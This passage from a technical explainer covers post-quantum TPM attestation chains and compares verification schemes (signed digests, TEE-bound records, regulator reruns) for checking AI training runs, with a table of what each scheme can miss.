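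The verifier has to check the algorithm at every link in the chain, because an ML-DSA attestation key is not enough if the other links use older algorithms. Someone who could forge the RSA signature on a certificate could certify a key of their own. Someone who could break an endorsement key that uses an older algorithm could answer the certificate authority's challenge without the TPM and get a certificate for a false attestation key.

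Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) gives buyers two terms to look for. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the profile, while a "PQC-upgradable" one can be brought up to that version by a firmware update that is itself safe from quantum attacks. In August 2026, the group was still preparing its certification programme for these TPMs. Until the programme opens, buyers have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

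### Choosing a scheme

A company that checks its own work mainly wants to catch mistakes, such as a job that loaded last month's dataset, and ordinary digests are enough for that. A customer has to consider that a supplier may lie, but a small supplier is unlikely to attack the hardware or get a cloud company to help.

When a developer owns its data centre and has much to lose from an honest record, a regulator should rely on digests it received early and on reruns it carries out itself. The reruns require legal access to the files. If the data or weights must stay secret, the nearest substitute is TEE-bound records from machines guarded by an outside party.

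| Purpose | Weakest adequate scheme | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal error checking | Digests of the inputs and checkpoints, signed with an ordinary key | Deliberate falsification by staff |
| Supplier assurance | A reviewed, locked image on an independent cloud, with the customer's nonce or a timestamped quote | Collusion with the cloud provider, break-ins to the running system, and the base model's history |
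| Regulator facing an unwilling operator | Digests delivered before and during training, with random segments rerun on the regulator's own hardware | Small changes in segments that nobody reruns, and undeclared runs |
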